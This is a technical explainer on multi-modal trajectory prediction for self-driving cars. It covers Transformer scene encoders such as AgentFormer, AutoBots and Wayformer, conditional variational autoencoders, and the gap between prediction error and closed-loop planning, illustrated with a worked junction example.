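# Multi-modal trajectory prediction for autonomous driving: Transformers, variational autoencoders, and the gap between prediction error and closed-loop planning

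## Predicting what other vehicles will do, and planning around it

In autonomous driving, trajectory prediction means estimating where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these estimates because braking and turning take time, so it must commit to a manoeuvre before it knows what the drivers around it will do. Self-driving cars now face this problem on public roads. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported in September that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had brought its driverless taxi service to 14 cities. Researchers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle and any other road user whose motion it forecasts an agent.

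### The modular system

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of modules. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of the agents around the car, with the position, speed, heading and size of each. Prediction uses that list and a map to forecast where the agents will go. Planning chooses a trajectory for the ego vehicle, and control computes the steering, throttle and braking needed to follow it. The chain runs repeatedly as the car moves, and each new plan replaces the previous one.

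Forecasts often enter the planner as constraints. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) write planning as an optimisation problem in which the planner finds the control inputs that minimise a cost over the next N time steps, subject to the physics of the car, the traffic rules and the need to avoid collisions. The planner uses the predicted trajectories of the other agents to determine which space to avoid, and when. A wrong forecast therefore makes it avoid free road or treat road as free when another car is about to occupy it.

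Modular systems remain popular, according to Bouzidi and colleagues, because engineers can interpret, validate and develop each part separately. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may improve on detection scores that have little to do with planning, and a prediction module may produce futures the planner cannot use. End-to-end systems try to address this by using one learned system to turn sensor data into a driving plan, and training it to improve the final plan.

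The two designs have since been combined. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that trains end to end but still predicts the behaviour of other road users, and a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory the model generates. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives little detail. Nvidia has described a comparable design for its own platform. According to Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026), a classical stack and a learned reasoning stack each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks between them. A car may therefore still have to predict what other road users will do, even if it has no separate prediction module.

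### The prediction task

A predictor works from the agents' past tracks, a map and the state of the traffic signals. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic that gives each agent's bounding box and velocity ten times a second. Its map represents lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks and other features as lines and polygons sampled every half metre, and it includes the traffic lights and the lanes each one controls. The tracks are cleaner than any a moving car would have, because the labelling software ran offline and used later data as well as earlier data.

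The output is a series of future positions, usually covering 3 to 8 seconds. In the Waymo prediction challenge, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes it, a model receives one second of history and must predict the next eight. It may output six trajectories for each agent, each with a likelihood. At ten positions a second, each trajectory would consist of 80 pairs of coordinates and one likelihood, so all six would total 966 numbers per agent.

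Prediction gets harder as the horizon lengthens. Over one second, a car's position depends mostly on physics, since the car has little time to depart from its current motion. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) reports that a filter that only extrapolated each agent's motion was off by about half a metre after one second and by more than 10 metres after six. By then, a car's position depends on the road layout, the other traffic and what the driver wants.

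Nobody outside the car knows what the driver wants, so the thing to learn is a probability distribution. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes it as

P(Y | X, C),

where Y is the future trajectory, X the observed track and C the surrounding context, such as the map. The expression reads as the probability of each possible future, given everything the car has seen so far. One awkward fact about this distribution shapes much of the field. Each recording contains a single future. A dataset never holds the same scene played out twice, so a model can learn that a driver might have turned only by pooling many scenes that look alike.

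The main public datasets are Argoverse and its successor Argoverse 2, nuScenes, Lyft Level 5, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. They range from about 5.5 hours of driving in nuScenes to about 1,300 in nuPlan. In most of those hours, as Ettinger and colleagues note, cars drive straight ahead at a constant speed, so more hours do not necessarily provide more to learn from. Ettinger's team therefore searched a much larger archive for merges, unprotected turns and other interactions between two road users.

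### One junction, two futures

In a simple example, traffic keeps to the right, and the ego vehicle is about to drive straight through a junction as a car approaches from the opposite direction. Given everything the ego vehicle can observe, the oncoming car goes straight in 90% of cases and turns left across the ego vehicle's path in the other 10%. A few seconds later, its sideways distance from its original line of travel is 0 metres if it went straight and 10 metres if it turned. The numbers are invented and the geometry is crude, but they are enough to show why a single forecast is inadequate.

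If a car has a 0.9 probability of ending up at 0 metres and a 0.1 probability of ending up at 10 metres, a model that can output only one endpoint has to choose a single value for both outcomes. Forecasting 0 metres gives an expected squared error of 0.1 × 10² = 10. Forecasting 1 metre, the probability-weighted mean, gives 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9, the lowest possible value. Training the model to minimise squared error will therefore push its forecast towards 1 metre, although the car never ends up there.

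Adding a measure of uncertainty does not rescue the forecast. The variance around that mean is also 9, so the single Gaussian (bell curve) that fits best has a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 3 metres. Both figures are correct, and the picture they give is still badly wrong:

| Where the oncoming car ends up | True probability | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m to the side away from the turn | 0% | 16% |
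| Between 2 m and 8 m towards the turn | 0% | 36% |
| More than 9 m towards the turn | 10% | 0.4% |

The forecast puts about half of its probability on stretches of road where the car never ends up. It gives the turn, the only outcome that could cause a crash, about a twenty-fifth of its true probability. Forecasting only the likelier path avoids the false position at 1 metre, but the planner then gets no warning of the turn, which happens in one case out of ten.

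The planner needs both futures as separate predictions, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. Such a prediction is called multi-modal, and each distinct future is a mode. "Multi-modal" here does not refer to using several kinds of sensor. Cui and colleagues give the example of a car nearing a junction. Their single-trajectory model predicted a path roughly midway between going straight and turning right. The two-trajectory version predicted a separate path for each manoeuvre and assigned the right turn a slightly higher probability. Three time steps later, the car was still heading straight and the predicted probability of the turn had dropped sharply.

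Even when a prediction is sensible, the planner has to allow for the less likely outcome, as a crash in June 2022 shows. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a driverless Cruise robotaxi turning left as an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for right turns and buses. The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, as cars in a right-turn lane usually do, and enter the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard and stopped in the junction. The oncoming driver instead left the lane, went straight on and hit the robotaxi's rear right side. The police report put most of the blame on that driver, and Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type.

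### Marginal and joint prediction

When a scene contains several agents, a model can predict their futures separately or jointly. Marginal prediction gives each agent i its own distribution, P(Yᵢ | X, C). Joint prediction gives one distribution over the agents' combined futures, P(Y₁, …, Yₙ | X, C), so each mode specifies a trajectory for every agent.

For example, a pedestrian may be waiting at the side street that the oncoming car might turn into. The pedestrian steps out half the time, and the car turns only if the pedestrian stays on the kerb. The correct marginal forecasts are 50% for stepping out and 10% for the turn. A planner that multiplies them gets a 5% chance that the car turns while the pedestrian is crossing, which never happens, and a 5% chance that it turns across an empty crosswalk, which happens 10% of the time. The planner can also work out from the joint distribution,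 but not from the marginals, that the chance of a turn doubles to 20% once the pedestrian is clearly staying put.

*From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which marginal forecasts have two cars crossing the same junction at the same moment. Each path is plausible alone, but together they would result in a collision. A planner that relies on such a forecast may brake hard for no reason, drive far too timidly, or make an unsafe plan based on something that was never going to happen.

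Many marginal models take the surrounding agents into account when forecasting each one, as Ettinger and colleagues stress, but they do not coordinate the resulting forecasts. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues that joint models, in turn, assume idealised cooperation among all agents, which makes the forecast for the ego vehicle unreliable when a neighbouring agent does something unexpected. Its proposed method predicts the surrounding agents jointly and the ego vehicle separately.

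### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

The easiest way to test a predictor is to show it the start of a recording and measure how far its forecast is from what happened next. This is called open-loop evaluation, and the model's output has no effect on the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the ego vehicle acts on the output, nearly always in a simulator, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The other agents may replay their recorded paths regardless of what the ego vehicle does (non-reactive simulation) or respond to it (reactive simulation).

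Open-loop tests leave out a feedback loop described in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The forecast affects how the ego vehicle moves, which affects what other drivers do, which in turn determines whether the forecast was right. The paper calls the result of leaving this out a dynamics gap. Suppose the oncoming driver at the junction is hesitating. If one predictor forecasts a turn, the ego vehicle slows down, and the driver takes the opening and turns. If a different predictor forecasts no turn, the ego vehicle keeps its speed, and the driver stays back. Each forecast comes true when the ego vehicle acts on it, but a recording can contain only one of the two outcomes, so an open-loop test would mark one of the predictors wrong.

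Open-loop contests also require one forecast per scene, made at a single instant, whereas a car updates its forecasts continuously. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that the contests therefore don't measure temporal consistency, which is whether the predicted futures stay steady or change abruptly from one moment to the next.

### Two gaps between low error and good driving

Low error on recordings can fail to produce good driving in two ways. These are easy to confuse because researchers study both by comparing a distance error with a closed-loop driving score, often in the same simulator, nuPlan.

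One gap between prediction error and driving quality arises when a planner uses forecasts of other agents, because some errors affect the plan more than others of the same size. Suppose one predictor always forecasts that an oncoming car will go straight. It is exactly right nine times out of ten, but the tenth time the car turns and the forecast is 10 metres off, for an average error of 1 metre. A second predictor always gets the manoeuvre right but misplaces the car by 1 metre. Both have the same average error, but only the second gives the planner any forecast of a turn. Tran and colleagues study this gap, as do Bouzidi and colleagues, who found that a more accurate predictor does not always lead to better driving.

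The other gap concerns plans that copy a human driver. Many learned planners use ego-forecasting, which means they predict what the human driver did in the recording and use that prediction as the plan. The error is then the distance between the plan and the human's path, which is a questionable measure. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan et al., 2021) gives the example of a merge in which moving over now and moving over later are equally good, but a distance error penalizes whichever option the human did not take. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) shows a scene in which a simple rule-based planner takes a different lane from the human and scores badly against the recording, yet drives without trouble. A learned planner in the same scene picks the human's lane and scores well, but once it controls the car, its small errors compound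 until it leaves the road. This problem is called distribution shift, because the planner's own mistakes take it into situations that differ from those in the human driving it learned from.

Either gap can affect the same software, depending on how it is used. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* observes that a trajectory predictor queried afresh at every step is in effect an imitation policy, but one trained without the methods that teach such policies to cope with their own errors. A predictor that forecasts the oncoming car for a separate planner may produce forecasts the planner can't use, while one that steers the ego vehicle may copy a human without driving well.

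Dauner and colleagues found that planners which forecast the human driver's path more accurately tended to drive worse in simulation. This result concerns ego-forecasting, so it leaves open whether forecasting other vehicles more accurately would help a planner that chooses its own path. Bouzidi and colleagues explicitly separate the two questions. They paired learned predictors with optimisation-based planners because earlier nuPlan studies had concentrated on learned and end-to-end planners.

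## Encoding traffic and road layout with attention

A predictor's encoder turns the agents' tracks, the map and the traffic signals into numbers that the rest of the network can use to make a forecast. The leading encoders in recent years have been Transformers, which consist mainly of attention layers. In these layers, each element of the scene takes a weighted average of information from the other elements, using weights that the network computes from the data.

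### From a traffic scene to a list of vectors

Early predictors represented the scene as a top-down image and processed it with a convolutional network. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, say that this format causes rounding errors and takes a lot of computation. They credit VectorNet, a 2020 model, with starting the move to lists of geometric objects. In such a list, a lane boundary is a polyline, a chain of short straight segments, labeled with the type of line.

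Waymo's *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) forecasts one target agent at a time. On Waymo's data, the encoder's input list contains the target's own state (position, velocity, size and so on) at up to 11 time steps and the states of up to 64 nearby agents at the same steps. It also includes up to 512 nearby road features, which don't change over time, and up to 32 traffic lights with their state at each step. When every slot is full, the list has 11 + 704 + 512 + 352 = 1,579 elements.

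A lane segment and a moving car have different features, so a small learned layer converts each element x into a vector relu(Wx + b) of the same length, where relu sets negative numbers to zero. Attention can then mix any element with any other.

The list leaves out some useful information, such as visual cues from pedestrians and the angle of a vehicle's wheels, which Nayakanti and colleagues mention. In the junction example, the oncoming driver might already have turned the front wheels to the left, but this encoder would not receive that information.

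### The coordinate frame

Every position needs an origin and a reference direction, and the choice affects both accuracy and the amount of computation. Suppose the ego vehicle is at the origin, facing along the x axis, and an oncoming car is 40 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the left. A left turn increases the ego vehicle's y coordinate but decreases the oncoming car's. A model that uses this frame has to learn what a left turn looks like from every direction of approach.

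An agent-centred frame avoids this by placing the origin at the target agent and rotating the scene to match its heading, so all left turns look alike. Wayformer uses this frame. The drawback is that forecasting 30 agents means encoding the scene 30 times.

In a scene-centred model, all agents share one coordinate frame, so the model encodes the scene once. *Scene Transformer* (2021) uses this approach, with the self-driving car at the origin on Waymo's data. *Narrowing the Coordinate-frame Gap in Behavior Prediction Models* (2022) reports that scene-centred models are faster but tend to be less accurate, and proposes training them to imitate the forecasts of an agent-centred model. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) points out that scene-centred models do worst far from the self-driving car. One likely reason is that the training data over-represents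 agents near the origin.

A relative, or query-centred, frame describes each element in its own coordinates and then separately describes how each pair of elements is arranged. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, following a 2023 model called QCNet, describe element u as seen from element v with

r(u→v) = [distance, bearing of u from v's heading, difference in heading, time gap],

where the time gap applies only to elements from different moments. Seen from the oncoming car, the ego vehicle is about 40.2 metres away at a bearing of 5 degrees, with a heading difference of 180 degrees. These numbers stay the same however one moves or rotates the whole junction.

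Relative frames give good accuracy without re-encoding the scene for each agent, but they use a lot of memory. Thirty agents form 900 ordered pairs, and each pair needs its own description. Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *DRoPE*, call the conflict between accuracy, time and memory an "impossible triangle". To save memory, designers who choose relative frames usually let each agent attend only to its nearest neighbours.

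### Queries, keys and values

Three learned matrices convert each element's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of element i's query with element j's key determines how much of j's value goes into i's new vector:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Attention for the whole scene at once is computed as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the queries and keys. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

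In this example with invented numbers, the oncoming car at the junction has the query (1, 2, 0, 1), so d = 4 and √d = 2. It can attend to three other elements: the lane that turns into the side street, the pedestrian waiting there, and a parked car.

| Element | Key | q·k / 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning lane | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| Pedestrian | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
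| Parked car | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 0) = (0.67, 0.24). Without the pedestrian it would be (0.88, 0). If the first number stands for "there is a way to turn left" and the second for "someone may be in the way", later layers can use the difference between these outputs to give the turn a lower probability when the pedestrian is there. Real vectors have a hundred or more entries, and nobody assigns meanings to the entries.

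The network then adds the output to the car's own vector, passes the sum through a small feed-forward network and repeats the process in the next layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which run the same calculation in parallel with different matrices.

A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention treats the scene as an unordered set. This suits agents, which have no natural order, but the order of time steps matters, so designers add a time stamp to each state.

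### AgentFormer: one long sequence

AgentFormer puts every state of every agent into a single sequence. Yuan, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *AgentFormer*, take N agents over H past steps plus the present one, which gives N(H+1) elements, and apply attention to all of them together. The pedestrian's position a second ago can then directly affect the vector for the car's current state. (The model also uses latent variables to represent each agent's intentions.)

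Flattening the scene like this removes the information about which states belong to the same agent. Numbering the agents, just as the model numbers the time steps, would restore this information, but the numbers would be arbitrary. The same scene could then produce a different forecast if the pedestrian were agent 2 instead of agent 1.

Yuan and colleagues instead use one pair of query and key matrices when two elements belong to the same agent, and a different pair when they don't. A mask M selects between them:

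Mᵢⱼ = 1 if i mod N = j mod N, and 0 otherwise

A = M ⊙ (Q_self K_selfᵀ) + (1 − M) ⊙ (Q_other K_otherᵀ)

⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and softmax(A/√d)V gives the output as before. The sequence lists all agents at the first step, then all agents at the second, and so on. With three agents, elements 2, 5 and 8 all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so they represent the same agent at three different times.

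The team removed or replaced parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The nuScenes errors below are given as minADE, the average distance between the recorded trajectory and the closest of K predicted trajectories.

| Version | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentFormer | 1.86 m | 1.45 m |
| No map | 1.97 m | 1.58 m |
| Separate Transformers for time and agents | 1.99 m | 1.54 m |
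| Numbered agents | 2.01 m | 1.63 m |
| No information about agent identity | 2.02 m | 1.55 m |

Compared with leaving out agent identity, numbering the agents made almost no difference with five trajectories and did worse with ten. Without agent identity, the single sequence did only about as well as separate Transformers for time and agents, so the improvement seems to depend on combining direct attention across time with a way to tell agents apart.

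### AutoBots: alternating attention

*Latent Variable Sequential Set Transformers for Joint Multi-Agent Motion Prediction* (Girgis, Golemo and colleagues, 2021) presents AutoBots, a model that alternates between two kinds of layer. Time layers apply attention to a single agent's states at different steps, and agent layers apply it to all the agents at a single step. Since time layers never mix agents, the model doesn't need to number the agents or use a mask to keep their histories separate. Girgis and colleagues prove that reordering the agents in the input reorders the outputs in the same way and has no other effect.

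Alternating is much cheaper. For 30 agents and 11 time steps, the number of query–key pairs is:

- **Joint attention:** (30 × 11)² = 108,900
- **Alternating attention:** 30 × 11² + 11 × 30² = 3,630 + 9,900 = 13,530

One joint layer therefore compares about eight times as many pairs as a time layer and an agent layer combined. For N agents and S steps, the ratio is NS/(N + S), which grows as either number increases. The drawback of using separate layers is that information takes a less direct route. The pedestrian's position a second ago can affect the car's current vector only through the pedestrian's current vector or the car's earlier one.

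It is hard to tell from AutoBots and AgentFormer whether alternating attention hurts accuracy. With ten trajectories on nuScenes, AutoBots had an error of 1.05 metres and AgentFormer 1.45, but that version of AutoBots forecast only one agent, while AgentFormer forecast all of them. Nayakanti and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by trying both kinds of attention in the same model, Wayformer. They found no real difference on Waymo's data, where the final-position error of the best of six trajectories (minFDE) was 1.128 metres with joint attention and 1.126 with alternating attention.

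In AutoBots, letting agents attend to each other reduced collisions between their predicted trajectories, especially in the decoder, which generates their futures. Girgis and colleagues tested this on TrajNet++, a synthetic dataset with many close interactions. A version with no attention between agents produced 1,827 collisions. Adding it to the encoder alone reduced the count to 1,144, and adding it to the decoder as well reduced it to 139. Extra depth also helped more in the decoder, where going from one layer to three cut collisions from 273 to 123. The same change in the encoder cut them only to 227.

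### Wayformer: early fusion and a shorter list

AgentFormer and AutoBots both processed the map separately, as an image, and combined it with the tracks later. Wayformer compared late, early and hierarchical fusion, which differ in when the inputs are combined. In late fusion, the agents, road and traffic lights each have their own encoder, and only the decoder combines their outputs. In early fusion, a single encoder receives all the inputs. Hierarchical fusion uses separate encoders followed by a shared one.

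The best fusion method depended on how quickly the model had to run. Late fusion was the most accurate among models that ran in under 16 milliseconds, and hierarchical fusion was better between 16 and 32. Above 32 milliseconds, early fusion matched hierarchical fusion with a simpler design. The choice mattered less as the models got larger.

Early fusion makes joint attention computationally demanding, because 1,579 elements form about 2.5 million pairs per layer for each target agent. Alternating attention doesn't solve this problem. An agent layer needs every element at every time step, so Nayakanti and colleagues had to copy the road features to all 11 time steps, which would raise the total to 6,699 elements. They found that alternating sped up only the late-fusion models.

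Latent queries worked better. They are a fixed set of learned vectors that collect information from the full list in the first layer and replace it in all later layers. Wayformer's benchmark model used 192 of them, so the first layer compares about 303,000 pairs and each later layer about 37,000. In Wayformer's tests, latent queries made the models 2 to 16 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy.

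### Encoders in 2025 and 2026

These three models are now mainly of historical interest, although later designs still use their ideas. The biggest change since then has been the move to relative frames. As late as 2023, *Real-Time Motion Prediction via Heterogeneous Polyline Transformer with Relative Pose Encoding* said that few researchers discussed these frames because they had shown no clear advantage. QCNet appeared the same year, and many later models adopted its approach.

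Zhou and colleagues still used QCNet's encoder in the model that won Waymo's 2025 contest for predicting interacting agents, though they changed how the model outputs predicted trajectories. Its minFDE was 1.69 metres, against 2.09 for the next best model in their comparison. It remains the latest winner because Waymo is not holding formal contests in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, although the leaderboards are still open.

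On Argoverse 2, the newer models DeMo (2024), DONUT (2025) and MoCAR (2026) have test errors of 1.16 to 1.17 metres, against 1.29 for QCNet. DONUT and MoCAR have no separate encoder. Instead, one network processes the past and then generates the future in segments. After each segment, it moves the local frame to the predicted end point and gathers the lanes and agents near that point. MoCAR compresses each 1.5-second segment into 24 numbers and passes them directly to the next step, whereas DONUT must re-encode each predicted segment.

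Updating the frame helps most when a vehicle turns. Xu, Cheng and Sester separated out 3,007 validation cases in which the heading changed by at least 45 degrees:

| Model | minFDE, turns | minFDE, other cases | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.37 m | 1.10 m | 36 ms |
| DONUT | 2.01 m | 1.07 m | 127 ms |
| MoCAR | 1.99 m | 1.07 m | 67 ms |

This fits the junction example. If the oncoming car turns left, the lanes and pedestrians that matter a few seconds later are on the side street, away from its original path. But even the best of these models has nearly twice the error on turns, and both newer models take longer to run than QCNet.

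Other researchers have tried to get the benefits of relative frames without storing every pair. Zhao and colleagues rotate each agent's query and key by an angle that depends on its own position or heading, so that their dot product depends only on the difference. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling*, use geometric algebra in a model called DriveGATr. Part of their method relies on a simple identity for the distance between two points:

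−|pᵢ − pⱼ|² = 2pᵢ·pⱼ − |pᵢ|² − |pⱼ|²

The right-hand side is a dot product between four numbers that depend only on i and four that depend only on j. Ordinary attention can therefore account for distance using one short list of numbers per element, without a table of pairs.

The DriveGATr team compared four encoders with the same base architecture on traffic simulation, using Waymo's realism score, where higher is better. A plain scene-centred Transformer scored 0.726, one with stored relative positions 0.725, one with Zhao and colleagues' rotations 0.721, and DriveGATr 0.762. To fit in memory, the version with stored relative positions could attend to only eight agents and four map elements, while DriveGATr could attend to all of them. When the team limited DriveGATr to four map elements, its score on a smaller validation set fell from 0.762 to 0.748, so access to the whole map may explain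 more than a third of the difference between these two encoders. The team also used its own versions of the rival methods, and it tested simulation rather than forecasting.

Some recent work also considers that a car runs its predictor repeatedly as it drives. *SHARP* (2026) combines the previous moment's encoding with the current one instead of starting from scratch each time.

### How encoding errors show

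A model that makes poor use of the map predicts trajectories that leave the road. When Girgis and colleagues removed the map from AutoBots, the share of predicted trajectories that left the drivable area rose from 3% to 22%. The average error of the best of ten trajectories rose much less, from 1.05 to 1.35 metres, because it doesn't include the other nine. AgentFormer's error rose by less than 10% without its map. A predictor can have a fairly low distance error even when many of its forecasts cross kerbs or pass through buildings.

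Weak attention between agents shows up as collisions in the predicted trajectories, as in the TrajNet++ experiment. Errors that grow with distance from the ego vehicle suggest a problem with a scene-centred frame. If perception misses an agent, as Girgis and colleagues note, the encoder receives no data on it and the forecast leaves it out.

Engineers don't need recorded future trajectories to check whether a model's predictions depend on the coordinate frame. Xu, Chen and colleagues rotated a scene by 90 degrees, moved it 100 metres and ran their models again. DriveGATr's trajectories rotated and moved with the scene, but the plain Transformer's changed substantially relative to it, even though its training had included randomly rotated and shifted scenes.

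## Training a variational autoencoder to sample possible futures

An encoder describes the scene, but the predictor still has to turn that description into several futures. At the junction, the same description should lead to a straight path 90% of the time and a left turn 10% of the time. One solution is to give the network a random input, z, along with the scene, so that different values of z produce different futures. This latent variable is usually a list of numbers, often 32 for each agent, and represents whatever the sensors can't observe, such as what the driver wants. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) learns from recordings what the different values of z should mean.

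### The likelihood and its lower bound

Let X be everything the car has observed, including the map, and let Y be the future. In a CVAE, the probability of a future is an average over all values of z:

p(Y | X) = ∫ p(Y | X, z) p(z | X) dz

The prior, p(z | X), is the distribution of z given only the scene X. The decoder, p(Y | X, z), maps the scene and one value of z to a trajectory. Suppose that at the junction z is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), and the decoder outputs a turn whenever z is above 1.28. This happens in 10% of draws, so the model gives both manoeuvres their correct probabilities.

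Training should raise log p(Y | X) for the recorded futures, but the integral in p(Y | X) can't be computed exactly because the decoder is a neural network. Averaging over random draws from the prior would work in principle, but most draws would contribute almost nothing. If the driver in a recording turned, nine draws out of ten decode to a straight path. With a decoder that treats its errors as Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a path that is 10 metres off gets a weight of e⁻⁵⁰ relative to an exact match, which is practically zero. With 32 latent numbers per agent, useful draws can be far rarer than one in ten.

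The CVAE therefore uses another distribution, q(z | X, Y), called the approximate posterior. It depends on the recorded future and concentrates on values of z that could have produced it. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

log p(Y | X) = log E_q[ p(Y | X, z) p(z | X) / q(z | X, Y) ],

where E_q is the average over values of z drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

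log p(Y | X) ≥ E_q[ log p(Y | X, z) ] − KL( q(z | X, Y) ‖ p(z | X) ).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which training maximises. It is lower than the true log-likelihood by the divergence between q and the exact posterior p(z | X, Y), so a more accurate q makes the bound tighter.

E_q[log p(Y | X, z)] is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder can recover the recorded trajectory from z, and for a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance it is just the negative squared error, scaled and shifted by constants. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a single latent number with prior N(0, 1) and posterior N(μ, σ²), it is

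KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If the posterior for one recording is N(1, 0.5²), this gives ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Moving the mean accounts for 0.50 of the total and narrowing the distribution for 0.32. If the posterior were N(0, 1), the divergence would be zero and z would carry no information about the recorded future.

The reconstruction term favours a posterior that specifies z precisely, while the KL term pulls the posterior towards the prior. Training needs both terms. Without the KL term, the posterior could assign each recording its own remote region of the latent space, and random draws from the prior would never fall in those regions.

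### Three networks and one random draw

Dulian and Murray (2021), in *Multi-modal anticipation of stochastic trajectories in a dynamic environment*, describe the three networks that make up a CVAE:

- The prior network receives X and outputs the mean and standard deviation of z.
- The posterior network, also called the recognition network, receives X and the recorded future Y and outputs another mean and standard deviation.
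- The decoder receives X and one value of z and outputs a trajectory.

In each training step, the posterior network looks at the true future, the model draws a z from the resulting distribution, and the decoder tries to reproduce the future from X and z. The random draw causes a difficulty. Training works by calculating how a small change in each network weight would affect the error, and a random number generator has no derivative. The reparameterisation trick avoids this by drawing ε from N(0, 1) and computing

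z = μ + σε.

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, z is 0.8. If the network had output a mean of 1.1, z would have been 0.9. Because the randomness is all in ε, the training algorithm can compute how μ and σ affect the error.

On the road there is no recorded future, so the model can't use the posterior network. Instead, it draws several values of z from the prior and decodes each one into a trajectory. Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that it can draw as many as computing time allows. Dulian and Murray simplify the prior further by always drawing from N(0, I), whatever the scene. *Conditional Flow Variational Autoencoders for Structured Sequence Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a fixed prior like this as a strong constraint, since a quiet road and a busy junction then have the same distribution of z and the decoder has to account for all the differences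 between them.

A planner also needs to know how likely each trajectory is, and a plain CVAE doesn't provide this. Janjoš, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) note in *Conditional Unscented Autoencoders for Trajectory Prediction* that many designers add a separate classifier network to estimate the probabilities.

### From DESIRE to AgentFormer

DESIRE (2017) used a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) to generate candidate trajectories from an agent's past motion, then scored them with a separate module. Trajectron++ (2020) used a discrete latent variable z instead of a continuous one, so the integral over z became a sum over a fixed number of values. Researchers still use both approaches.

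On the Stanford Drone dataset, which contains pedestrians, cyclists and cars filmed from above, a simple baseline called Shotgun had a lower error than two early CVAEs. Shotgun extrapolates each agent's motion in ten fixed ways by varying its direction and speed. In a comparison by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Shotgun's error after four seconds was 4.5 pixels, against 5.3 for DESIRE and 4.6 for a later CVAE (measured at a fifth of the original image resolution). Their own model, which has a more flexible prior, reduced the error to 3.5 pixels.

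AgentFormer, by Yuan and colleagues, combines a CVAE with a Transformer that uses agent-aware attention. It gives each agent its own latent intention, a list of 32 numbers. The prior network averages each agent's encoded features over the past time steps and converts the result into a mean and standard deviation. The posterior network does the same with the future time steps, but first applies attention across all agents' future trajectories. The intention it infers for the oncoming driver can therefore depend on what the pedestrian did.

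The decoder generates the future one time step at a time, feeding each predicted position back in as input. It attaches each agent's intention to that agent's position before applying attention, so every intention can affect every trajectory. This is essential because the prior treats the intentions as independent given the past. In the junction example, the model may draw "turn" for the car and "step out" for the pedestrian in the same sample, and only the decoder can then prevent the two paths from conflicting, for instance by making the car wait.

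Yuan and colleagues tested this design by attaching the intentions after the decoder's attention layers, so that one agent's intention could no longer influence another agent's path. On nuScenes, the average error of the best of five trajectories rose from 1.86 to 1.95 metres, and that of the best of ten rose from 1.45 to 1.50. The increase was proportionally larger on pedestrian datasets, from 0.23 to 0.27 metres.

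After training the CVAE, the team froze it and trained a separate sampler to choose better values of z than random draws from the prior. For each agent n and each of K samples, the sampler outputs a matrix A and a vector b, and computes

zₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ εₙ + bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾.

Its loss has three parts. The first is the squared error of the sample closest to the recorded future. The second is the KL divergence from the prior, which discourages implausible intentions. The third penalises similar trajectories by averaging exp(−d²/σ_d) over all pairs of samples, where d² is the squared distance between two predicted futures. On nuScenes σ_d is 20, so the penalty for a pair is 0.95 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.007 at 100.

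The sampler makes it more likely that at least one trajectory includes the turn, but it also changes how often the turn appears, so three of six samples may turn even when the probability of a turn is only 10%. AgentFormer's ablations don't include a version without the sampler, so they don't show how much of the model's accuracy comes from it.

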